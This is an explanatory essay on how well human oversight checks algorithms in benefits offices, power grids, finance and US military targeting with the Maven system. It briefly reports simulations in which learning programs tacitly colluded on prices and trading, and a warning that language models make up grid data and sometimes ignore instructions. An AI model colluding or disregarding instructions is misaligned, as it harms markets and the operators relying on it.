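Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review or approve the output. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these rules can make matters worse. The rules depend on people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases and to make exceptions where it is too rigid. According to Green, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.

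If he is right, human review fails as a safeguard, and the promise of it also makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame, and the vendor and the policymakers who chose the system face less scrutiny. In the invented benefits office, the official would have to explain the refusal, while the supplier of the software that misread the payslip might never hear about it.

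The evidence on whether people follow algorithms is mixed. Judges in Wisconsin disagreed with the tool's recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it. That doesn't refute Green, because oversight requires people to disagree in the right cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the tool recommended bail and cases where it recommended release, and found no clear sign that judges were overriding it correctly.

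One reply to Green is that oversight can work if reviewers have enough time, independent information and real authority. The research gives some support for the first two conditions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less information. An official who can open the photograph of a payslip may find a misread figure that they could not check from a summary alone.

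The third condition seems necessary but not sufficient. The Wisconsin judges had legal authority and could consider the case for themselves, but their decisions were no more accurate with the tool than without it. None of these studies varied time, information and authority together, so the reply remains a plausible hypothesis.

Checking the original documents also takes a lot of time. If officials in the benefits office spend 40 minutes per claim doing so, the 600 claims in the queue take 400 hours a month, compared with 50 hours if they spend 5 minutes on each. An office that bought software to save time has a strong reason to choose the shorter review, and a rule that only requires a human decision allows it to. Green's criticism is strongest against such rules, which require a reviewer but don't specify the conditions of the review.

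An office could test its reviewers by planting wrong recommendations in files whose correct outcome it knows, with a check to stop any from affecting a real person. If officials caught 20 of 50 planted errors, the office would know that they missed 60%. It would need a separate test for the 9,400 claims outside the queue, because officials never open them.

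## Electricity: forecasts, outage reviews and control

Grid operators have much less time to question a recommendation than a benefits official, who can often set a file aside until the next day. Electricity is hard to store on a large scale, so supply has to match demand second by second. If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value of 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe and China. If it drops too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. To avoid that, operators deliberately cut off some customers first.

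The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances electricity supply and demand for more than 27 million customers and about 1,250 generating units, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Months ahead, a grid operator's staff review requests to take lines and power stations out of service for maintenance. The day before, they forecast demand, wind and sunshine and schedule the power stations, some of which need hours to start. During the day, a program recalculates every few minutes how much each station should produce to get the cheapest mix that doesn't overload a line. Automatic controls make smaller corrections within seconds, while operators watch for alarms and step in when something fails.

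AI can be used at any of these stages, but forecasting is its most established use. By August 2025 ERCOT was using two machine-learning forecasts, one for the charge left in the state's batteries and one for large customers with flexible demand. Both cover up to a week ahead and update every hour. The main forecast averages the results of seven kinds of model, and ERCOT runs a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

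### The layers of industrial control

The closer an AI model is to the physical equipment, the less time a person usually has to catch its mistakes. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC sort examples of AI by the Purdue model, a widely used scheme that ranks industrial computers by their distance from the equipment.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices that move or switch things | Supplies data for predictive models |
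| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2 | Screens and control systems for one process | Predictive models find early signs of faults and alert operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site or region | Predictive models estimate when equipment needs maintenance and recommend actions |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents help with office processes, and other AI looks for security threats |

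On a grid, level 0 would include a temperature sensor in a transformer, and level 1 the small computer that turns on its cooling fans. A faulty model at level 1 could leave the fans off before anyone noticed the fault. A language model at level 4 might put the wrong date in a maintenance report, and staff could have days to spot the error.

A model can have a lot of influence over equipment it doesn't operate. For example, power stations start up or stay idle because of a model that forecasts demand for a whole state.

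### From a forecast error to a shortage

Suppose demand on a grid will reach 50,000 megawatts (MW) tomorrow evening, but the forecast is 2% too low. The operator plans for 49,000 MW, which is 1,000 MW too little, about the output of one large power station. These figures are invented.

The operator has also scheduled 2,500 MW of reserves, capacity that can produce more power at short notice. In the evening, 1,000 MW of this covers the forecast error. Nobody loses power, though electricity probably costs more. Only 1,500 MW of reserves remain for other problems. Then a 1,200 MW power station fails, which leaves 300 MW. If another 500 MW fails before the operator can start more stations, some customers will lose power. With an accurate forecast, the operator would still have had 1,300 MW after the first failure and could have covered the second.

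The scheduling program used the forecast as an input and the operator approved a schedule that looked normal, so the grid ran with thinner reserves without anyone deciding that it should. Operators may still be able to correct the error, because newer forecasts arrive during the day and some gas turbines can start quickly. A bias that appears only in conditions that are rare in the model's data is more dangerous than one that appears every evening, which is easy to find and remove.

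The example doesn't show how much difference AI made. If the older forecasting method would also have been 2% too low, the AI forecast didn't change the schedule that day. A fair test would be to run the old and new forecasts side by side and count how often they lead to different schedules. Public tests of weather and grid models measure forecast accuracy, which is only part of the difference AI makes.

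In February 2021, electricity demand in Texas peaked at 69 gigawatts (GW), while earlier planning figures put a typical winter peak at 57 GW and an extreme one at 67 GW, according to Kroposki's talk slides, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. The blackouts that month had more to do with power stations failing in the cold than with a forecast 2 GW too low. The planning figures did not come from an AI model, but a model trained on earlier Texas winters would have had very few comparable days to learn from.

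### Outage reviews in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has gone beyond forecasting and applies language models to outage requests. A company that wants to repair a line or a generator asks to take it out of service, and CAISO checks whether the grid can manage without it. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who both work for CAISO, compare this work to airport security because every request needs checking and a single error can have serious consequences. The details of each request go into later market and reliability studies, so a wrong date or a missing line can affect other teams' calculations weeks afterwards.

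The most detailed description of the system comes from its supplier, Open Access Technology International (OATI). Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that CAISO, as reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day. About 3,000 outages are active at any time. Reviewing the requests takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages.

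OATI's system, Genie, is now in production. Every night it analyses over 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It compares them with past outages, checks how they affect the grid model and the market, and flags anomalies for reviewers to see in the morning. One of its agents answers questions about operating procedures with citations, and another monitors critical outages as conditions change. Reviewers keep final authority and can see the evidence behind each recommendation.

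The 40 hours are people's time across several teams and stages of review, while the eight minutes are computing time for one nightly analysis, so the two figures aren't a before-and-after comparison. Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, doesn't report how many hours the analysts spend now.

He also does not give a miss rate, the share of serious problems that the system fails to flag. When someone at the conference session he describes asked how to test for these false negatives, the panel recommended comparing the AI with older methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people in the process as a second line of defence.

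The quality of that second line depends on which requests the reviewers read. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 of 500 requests contain a serious error and that the system flags 60 requests, including 17 of those 20. Three errors remain among the 440 unflagged requests. Reviewers may find them if they still read all 500 requests, but not if they save time by reading only the flagged 60. The nightly analysis would take eight minutes in both cases. CAISO could estimate the miss rate by having analysts fully check a random tenth of the unflagged requests, which in this example would turn up about one error every three nights.

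Independent evidence is scarce. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* covers an earlier stage, when operators were still testing the agents one by one, and takes most of its information from an OATI vice-president. CAISO planned to measure success first by time saved, and was still working out how long a review took without the tool. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 year in review* calls the project a pilot. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), a notice for an OATI-sponsored conference session, still described the platform as "being developed" in February 2026, so it has probably not been in routine use for long.

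The Californian system also doesn't fit neatly into the agencies' table. Reviewing requests is largely paperwork, which suits levels 4 and 5, but an agent that monitors critical outages as conditions change is much closer to live operations. Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology in 2024. Whether Genie would count as one depends on where the boundary of operational technology is drawn.

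### What limits AI's authority

Grid engineers can check whether an AI system's plan is physically workable with software that calculates how power would flow through every line. In a standard test called contingency analysis, they repeat the calculation with one line or power station missing at a time. If the loss of one line would overload another, they can reject the plan, however convincing its explanation.

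Language models' output needs checking. On the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that the models make up categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions. His laboratory's design therefore has AI agents call conventional power-flow software instead of estimating the flows themselves. OATI claims that agents can rerun a contingency analysis to test their own recommendations.

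But a physics-based check is only as reliable as its data about the grid. If the outage record wrongly lists a line as available, the software will do its calculations as if the line were in service. ERCOT traced most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market to faulty input data for the dispatch program. Its rule-based checks were slow and prone to error, and some data problems could go unnoticed for over six months. In 2025 ERCOT was developing a machine-learning tool to find them sooner.

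Professional certification also limits AI's role in control rooms. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, requires certified people in these rooms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), by an engineering lead at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists this requirement among the hurdles for AI. An AI system can advise a certified operator, but the operator remains responsible.

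NERC's security standards may restrict AI even more. Kroposki and Choi, who work at the same laboratory, both say that the standards rule out cloud services for control rooms. ERCOT says only that NERC may need to revise some definitions before grid operators can properly use the cloud, while Anderson pointed to demonstrations of cloud-based control-room software that complies with the rules. The exact limit is in dispute, but it clearly affects which AI control rooms can use. Many frontier models run only in the cloud, while a utility can run a smaller model with downloadable weights on its own computers, so the less capable model may be the only one available to a control-room operator.

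In their non-binding December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators limit active control by AI unless a person is involved, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and plan how to bypass an AI system that fails.

### Drift, stale data and false alarms

Even an AI system that only advises can become less reliable without any change to its software. This is called drift, and it happens when conditions no longer match the data the model learned from. A demand model trained before a county gained three data centres and thousands of home batteries may get that county's demand wrong every day. ERCOT expects to keep adjusting its models for this reason, and describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access.

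Even a good model can give wrong answers if its data is out of date. If a sensor feed freezes at 6 p.m., an agent that answers a question at 6:20 may describe the grid as it was at 6 p.m., when it was still safe. Anderson warned that old or poorly managed data can lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures, in which one failure overloads other equipment and causes more.

Alarms, by contrast, can give operators too much information. Kroposki gives a figure of 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. An AI system can group them and point to a likely cause, but it can also add false alarms of its own. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare the number of false positives with how often real faults occur. For example, a detector might check 10,000 readings a day, of which 10 come from real faults. If it catches 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other readings,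 it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in twelve is real. Operators who learn this may start ignoring all the alarms.

Kroposki's laboratory is developing an assistant for these situations. In an illustration on his slides, it interprets a burst of alarms, proposes steps such as rerunning a simulation or changing generator output, and asks the operator to answer yes or no. The operator still makes the decision, but when facing hundreds of alarms may have little time to examine the proposal before pressing yes.

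Kroposki says operators most need assistance during emergencies, but Choi notes that AI's training data may not include extreme cases. Operators could take over, but the agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills to do so. AI-assisted operation could therefore work well for years in ordinary weather but be least reliable in the worst storms.

### AI that acts without prior approval

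Machines have long acted on power grids without human approval. A protective relay, for example, disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second, following fixed settings that engineers can test in advance. The small models at level 1 of the agencies' table could also act without approval, within one piece of equipment, but a trained model's response to unfamiliar conditions is harder to predict than a relay's.

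A Chinese pilot may go further and let AI control a live grid. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a "dispatch agent" for the local grid in Xinchang County, where small-scale solar power is growing. The agent uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. It was operating on 12 June 2026, when solar output surged in hot weather. This is the strongest candidate for such control among recent Chinese projects, but a fast response could mean either that the agent acted on its own or that it produced a plan for a dispatcher to approve.

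The same ambiguity affects a much larger project, an AI platform that a hydropower company on the Yalong River launched in July 2026 for a base with 10 GW of hydro, wind and solar power. *China Focus* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, credits the platform with handling forecasts, dispatch, monitoring and market trading. A company official said it had cut the time needed to forecast river inflow and plan operations from one or two hours to about ten minutes, and had made the inflow forecasts about 5% more accurate. "Handling" dispatch could mean drafting a schedule for people to approve, or it could mean sending instructions straight to the turbines, which would give the AI far more authority.

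Other Chinese examples involve less autonomy. China Daily (2025) reported that an AI "virtual chief dispatcher" helped a human dispatcher in Jiaxing deal with a fault after a typhoon in July 2025. China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated an agent that writes a plan for a local network in ten minutes, but the plan is for future construction, not live control. The engineering paper *Large language model based power dispatch agent* (2026) describes the key capabilities and challenges of such agents as still unclear.

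People can also approve an AI's actions long before it takes them. In Chengdu, electric car owners can sell power back to the grid, and Xinhua reports a plan for AI to decide when the cars charge and discharge, within limits the owners set. An owner might require enough charge for 100 kilometres and then never see the individual decisions. The cars would join a virtual power plant, a system that coordinates many small devices as if they were one power station. China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.4 GW in June 2026, but that figure doesn't show how much of the capacity AI controls. Eco-Business' *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* describes AI use in these plants as being at a very early stage.

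## Finance: shared models and correlated decisions

In finance, many firms judge the same borrowers and trade the same shares, often with similar data, so one error can distort decisions at many firms on the same day. This is correlated failure, in which errors affect many organisations at once because they share a model, data or a supplier. By contrast, an error in a grid operator's demand forecast mostly affects that operator's grid.

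### What AI decides in finance

| Use | What the model produces | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | The chance that an applicant will fail to repay | Approval or refusal, a credit limit, an interest rate |
| Fraud screening | A suspicion score for a payment | The payment goes through, stops or waits for a check |
| Trading | A price forecast or an order | A purchase or sale |
| Portfolio risk | The amount a set of investments could lose | A fund sells, or a bank lowers its traders' limits |

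These systems vary in how much they can decide without a person. Fraud software often has to block a card payment by itself because a shopper at a till can't wait for an analyst, but a large business loan usually goes to a credit officer.

The newest British figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the mix of firms and the questions changed between the surveys, and most of the detailed findings come from only 105 firms.

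Among those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

Those answers concern agents, but finance automated many decisions with older models long before agents existed. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England's previous survey, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. That 2% is a share of uses, while the newer survey's 2% is a share of firms, so the two are not comparable. Neither is a share of decisions. A fraud model that screens a million payments a day counts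 as one use, the same as a tool that drafts the staff newsletter.

### How correlation changes the average error

Suppose several lenders each estimate the chance that a certain kind of borrower will default. Each lender's error is its estimate minus the true figure. If some lenders are too pessimistic and others too optimistic, the errors partly cancel across the market. The variance of the average error measures how much is left:

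> variance of the average error = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here n is the number of firms, σ is the standard deviation, or typical size, of one firm's error, and σ² is the variance of that error. The correlation ρ describes how closely any two firms' errors move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they move in lockstep. The formula assumes that all firms have the same σ, every pair has the same ρ, and each firm counts equally.

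It follows from adding up the errors. The variance of the sum is σ² for each of the n firms plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different firms. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is that total divided by n².

With 20 lenders and unrelated errors, the variance is σ²/20 and the standard deviation is 0.22σ. If the correlation is 0.6, the variance is σ²(0.6 + 0.4/20) = 0.62σ² and the standard deviation is 0.79σ. These 20 lenders cancel out only as much error as 1.6 independent ones would. More lenders would hardly help, because the standard deviation can't fall below 0.77σ.

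A shared model might be more accurate, which would make σ smaller. But it would have to cut each lender's error by about 72% to bring the average error back down to its independent level. A lender choosing a model sees only its own error, so it has a reason to switch for a 10% improvement, even if the market as a whole then makes worse decisions.

### From a shared error to lending cuts and sales

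In this invented example, restaurants have a 6% chance of defaulting, and each of 20 lenders stops lending to them if its own estimate exceeds 8%. The lenders' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each lender then has about a 16% chance of stopping by mistake, so on average about three of the 20 stop, however correlated their errors are.

The correlation between the lenders' errors determines how often most of them stop lending at the same time. If the errors were independent, more than half of the 20 lenders would stop together about one time in 15,000. With a correlation of 0.6, this would happen about one time in ten. A restaurant that three lenders refuse can try the other 17, but if 15 refuse, it may fail for lack of credit even if the business is sound.

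The shared error could come from training data that includes an unusual year for restaurants, such as one with pandemic closures. The error could also reinforce itself. Some restaurants that can't renew their loans will default, and those defaults enter the next round of training data as evidence that the pessimistic estimate was right.

Sales can spread faster, because each one changes the price that other firms' models use. Suppose 20 funds hold €1 billion each of the same bonds, and each sells a tenth of its holding when its risk model's estimate crosses a limit. Buyers will take €500 million a day at around the current price, so the market can absorb the €300 million that three funds would sell. If 15 funds sell on the same day, €1.5 billion of bonds is on offer and the price drops. The drop raises the risk estimates at the other five funds, which then sell too, even though their models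 may have been good.

The Bank of England is working with foreign authorities to simulate how AI agents might trade, focusing on herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов* adds that the researchers are looking at remedies, such as building public-policy aims into the agents' objectives.

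### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), argue that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even without an unexpected shock.

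In their basic model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a common algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, and any mistake in that list affects both firms. Separate rankings would add a second, independent judgement. Under some conditions, each firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse candidates than if neither had switched. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down every driver because each has a reason to take it.

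Applicants also face the risk that every lender will refuse them. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 10% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly refuse one sound applicant in 1,000. If they all use the same model, they will wrongly refuse one in ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani and colleagues, calls this outcome homogenization and tests for it on algorithmic-fairness datasets. Sharing training data reliably made models' outcomes more alike. Results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt for many tasks, because much depended on how they adapted it.

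Other theoretical work is less worrying. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much total welfare a hiring market can lose, compared with the best possible matching, when firms follow advice or act selfishly. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, but leaves open whether this holds in other models.

That result may apply better to ordinary lending than to a panic. If a firm wrongly passes over a good candidate, someone else gets the job, so part of one person's loss is another's gain. When 15 lenders stop lending to restaurants, the credit the restaurants lose may not go to anyone else. In a panic, falling bond prices also push more funds to sell, and hiring has no equivalent.

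### Correlated errors between language models

Buying models from different suppliers helps avoid monoculture only if those models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues took questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. They counted only shared mistakes because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

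The errors were correlated, more strongly between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and also between models that were individually accurate. As models improve, they seem to be converging on the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that better models may be more likely to give the same wrong answer because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. That explanation doesn't help a borrower whom two banks misjudge in the same way.

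Shared blind spots also weaken a common safeguard, using one model to check another. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10% of loan summaries. If a second model catches 90% of those mistakes, they remain in 1% of summaries. If the second model shares the first's blind spots and catches only half, they remain in 5%.

The study undermines the assumption that 20 banks with 20 different models would make independent errors. But none of this gives a value of ρ for lending, because the rate at which models agree on wrong answers isn't the correlation in the formula, and most of the language models that banks use don't decide who gets a loan.

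### Trading algorithms that learn to coordinate

Algorithms can also learn to coordinate when each firm uses its own. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple learning programs set prices for simulated competitors. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude, but they usually learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, which usually made undercutting unprofitable. Both programs then gradually raised their prices again.

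Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) ran a similar experiment with a simulated financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their programs traded on private information about an asset's value and learned to trade less aggressively, which protected their profits from competition. In some conditions, the threat of retaliation sustained this restraint, as in the pricing experiment. In others, the programs all stopped trading aggressively after unlucky losses because they shared the same flaw in how they learned.

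The second case is a correlated error that happens to profit those who make it. It could be hard to prosecute as collusion because there is no agreement or retaliation to find. Both experiments used small, artificial markets in which the programs could practise for a very long time, so they show that such coordination is possible but not how common it is on a real exchange.

### What firms and supervisors can see

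In the 2026 British survey, third-party systems made up 39% of reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material. The three largest suppliers accounted for 54% of the relationships in which firms used a supplier's model remotely through an API. According to Lewis Silkin, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts.

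These figures suggest where correlated errors could arise but don't measure them. If one bank uses a model to write code and another uses the same model to review loans, they share a supplier but few decisions. Even if a supplier truthfully tells a bank that its model is accurate, the bank still won't know whether its competitors' models would misjudge the same customers.

Suppliers can also change a model that many firms share. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a British public-private group on AI in finance said in February 2026 that firms may have little control over such updates and little notice of them. The members identified this as a potential source of correlated risk. They also thought that the speed and autonomy of advanced AI, together with shared dependencies, could cause correlated failures even among firms that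 use different models.

Supervisors have even less information. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes their monitoring efforts as at an early stage. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes a passage in which the FSB lists third-party dependencies, market correlations, cyber risks and model governance as particularly difficult to monitor, partly because data is limited and firms' use of AI is not transparent. Central Banking's *FSB urges tighter oversight of AI adoption in finance* reports that authorities also define AI differently and ask firms for different information.

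The board proposed direct and proxy indicators. A market share, such as the 54% above, is a proxy. A more direct measure would be to have 20 lenders run their models on the same files of past borrowers, whose repayment history the supervisor knows, and compare the models' mistakes. This would provide an estimate of ρ for lending, but the lenders would have to share confidential models or results.

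### Model-risk rules in the United States and Britain

Finance had rules for checking models long before today's AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997, and American regulators adopted a broader framework for model risk in 2011. On 17 April 2026 they replaced the 2011 framework and rescinded the 1997 guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

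The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas of the earlier guidance. Banks should normally validate a model before they first use it, compare its outputs with what later happens, and have independent experts challenge it. They should also validate vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps the code or data secret. The regulators also recommend looking at aggregate risk, which can arise when several models depend on the same assumptions, data or methods.

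The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for ignoring it, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They left out generative and agentic AI because they considered it too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores a loan application, but not a language model that summarises the same application for the loan officer. In April, according to KPMG, the agencies were planning to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

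Supervisory statement SS1/23 sets out model-risk principles for British banks. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that at meetings in late 2025, several firms praised the statement as pragmatic, but several also expected traditional validation to become unsustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Validators have tended to study how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is hardly feasible for a large language model. Some participants wanted more testing and monitoring of results instead.

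These rules give banks an advantage over sectors with no tradition of validation, and a good validator may well catch the unusual restaurant year in the training data. But validation mostly measures one bank's σ. Twenty banks could each pass with an accurate model even if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. The American guidance on aggregate risk also concerns only the models inside one bank.

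### The record so far

No financial crisis appears to have been traced to a shared AI model as of late 2026. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in April that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI, such as agents, in ways that posed systemic risk, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly. The October survey fits that judgement, since most agents were still advising people.

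Investors have also sold at the same time without AI, so AI may only add to an old problem. In the crash of October 1987, many large American investors followed portfolio insurance, a strategy that required them to sell as prices fell, and a presidential commission later held this partly responsible. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports the Bank of England's warning about "correlated momentum-driven positions" that could deepen a fall in share prices. That warning concerns investors who bet on AI companies, whatever software they use.

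The clean record is only weak evidence of safety. Few firms have given agents much authority, and if a shared model made a credit squeeze somewhat worse, supervisors would find that hard to detect with the data they have. Officials disagree about what to do. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, signalled a need for specific AI rules, because existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Legal 500 reports that Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, argued in November that delegating decisions to agents with their own aims is an old problem in finance. He emphasised governance, transparency and accountability, and did not call for new regulation.

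### British plans for AI stress tests

The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms would cope with sophisticated cyberattacks and the resulting disruption. It could show whether a bank can keep making payments during an attack, but not whether 20 lenders would misjudge the same restaurants.

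A system-wide exploratory scenario would suit that question better, because it follows a shock through many firms at once and includes their reactions to each other. The Bank is using one to study private markets, with a fall in AI valuations as part of the scenario, and expects to finish in 2027. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next scenario, but the Bank had not decided by October 2026, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Meanwhile, The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to stress-test their own AI systems and understand how far they rely on a single model. Firms can do this without learning anything about their competitors' models.

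## Defence: nominating targets at high volume

Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so a check can prevent a mistaken one only if it comes before the order to fire. The US military now prepares many of those orders with the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence, proposes targets and weapons, and passes on orders.

### From sensor data to an order to strike

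Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to find objects in drone video, because drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, pieces together how today's much larger system works from official demonstrations, press reports, a recent book and unpublished Palantir documents. These sources are better evidence of what Maven can do than of how staff use it in a war.

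Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a road in a war zone. Maven collects satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and written reports about the area and puts them on one map with the positions of friendly forces. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024.

A computer-vision model, which finds objects in images, then labels the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Analysts can confirm or correct the label, and they have good reason to check it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility,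 its accuracy fell below 30%. The models may have improved since.

The launcher can now go on a list of proposed targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can ask Maven to list targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Language models help by summarising documents and looking for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude did this work during the Iran campaign, although the Pentagon has since moved to replace it.

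Analysts choose many targets in advance and store them in a database, rather than starting from a new detection. A naval base that has stood in the same place for decades is usually one of these "deliberate" targets. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it has already listed. Maven can still rank a fixed target and plan the strike on it.

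For each target, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks weapons that could reach it, comparing their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. A person then approves or rejects the target in Maven's Target Workbench. According to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, operators there also prioritise targets and send orders directly to weapons systems. After the strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

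Maven therefore recommends, and a person gives the order. It has more influence earlier in the decision chain, because an analyst who looks only at the yellow boxes won't see a launcher that the model missed. People may also be playing a smaller part at that stage. In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that Maven would start sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence by June, with "no human hands" involved in producing or distributing it. Such reports can determine which places a commander considers striking.

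### The military's case for faster data fusion

Military officials argue that Maven improves decisions through data fusion, or combining information from many sources into one picture. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

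Speed can also make information more accurate, because a launcher that was beside the road at noon may have left by three, and a bus may have parked in its place. Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that commanders once waited hours for new satellite images but now get them in minutes, with the detected targets already marked. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said AI helps leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react.

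In exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

That comparison supports a claim about productivity, but it doesn't show whether the 20 people chose better targets or rejected more bad ones. The military has published no figures on either for Maven in combat. On quality, Stanley says in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. This is plausible, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, teams of people and machines performed worse on average than the better of the two working alone.

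### Users, strikes and recommendations

In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had publicly confirmed such use of algorithms for individual strikes. Two years later, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven.

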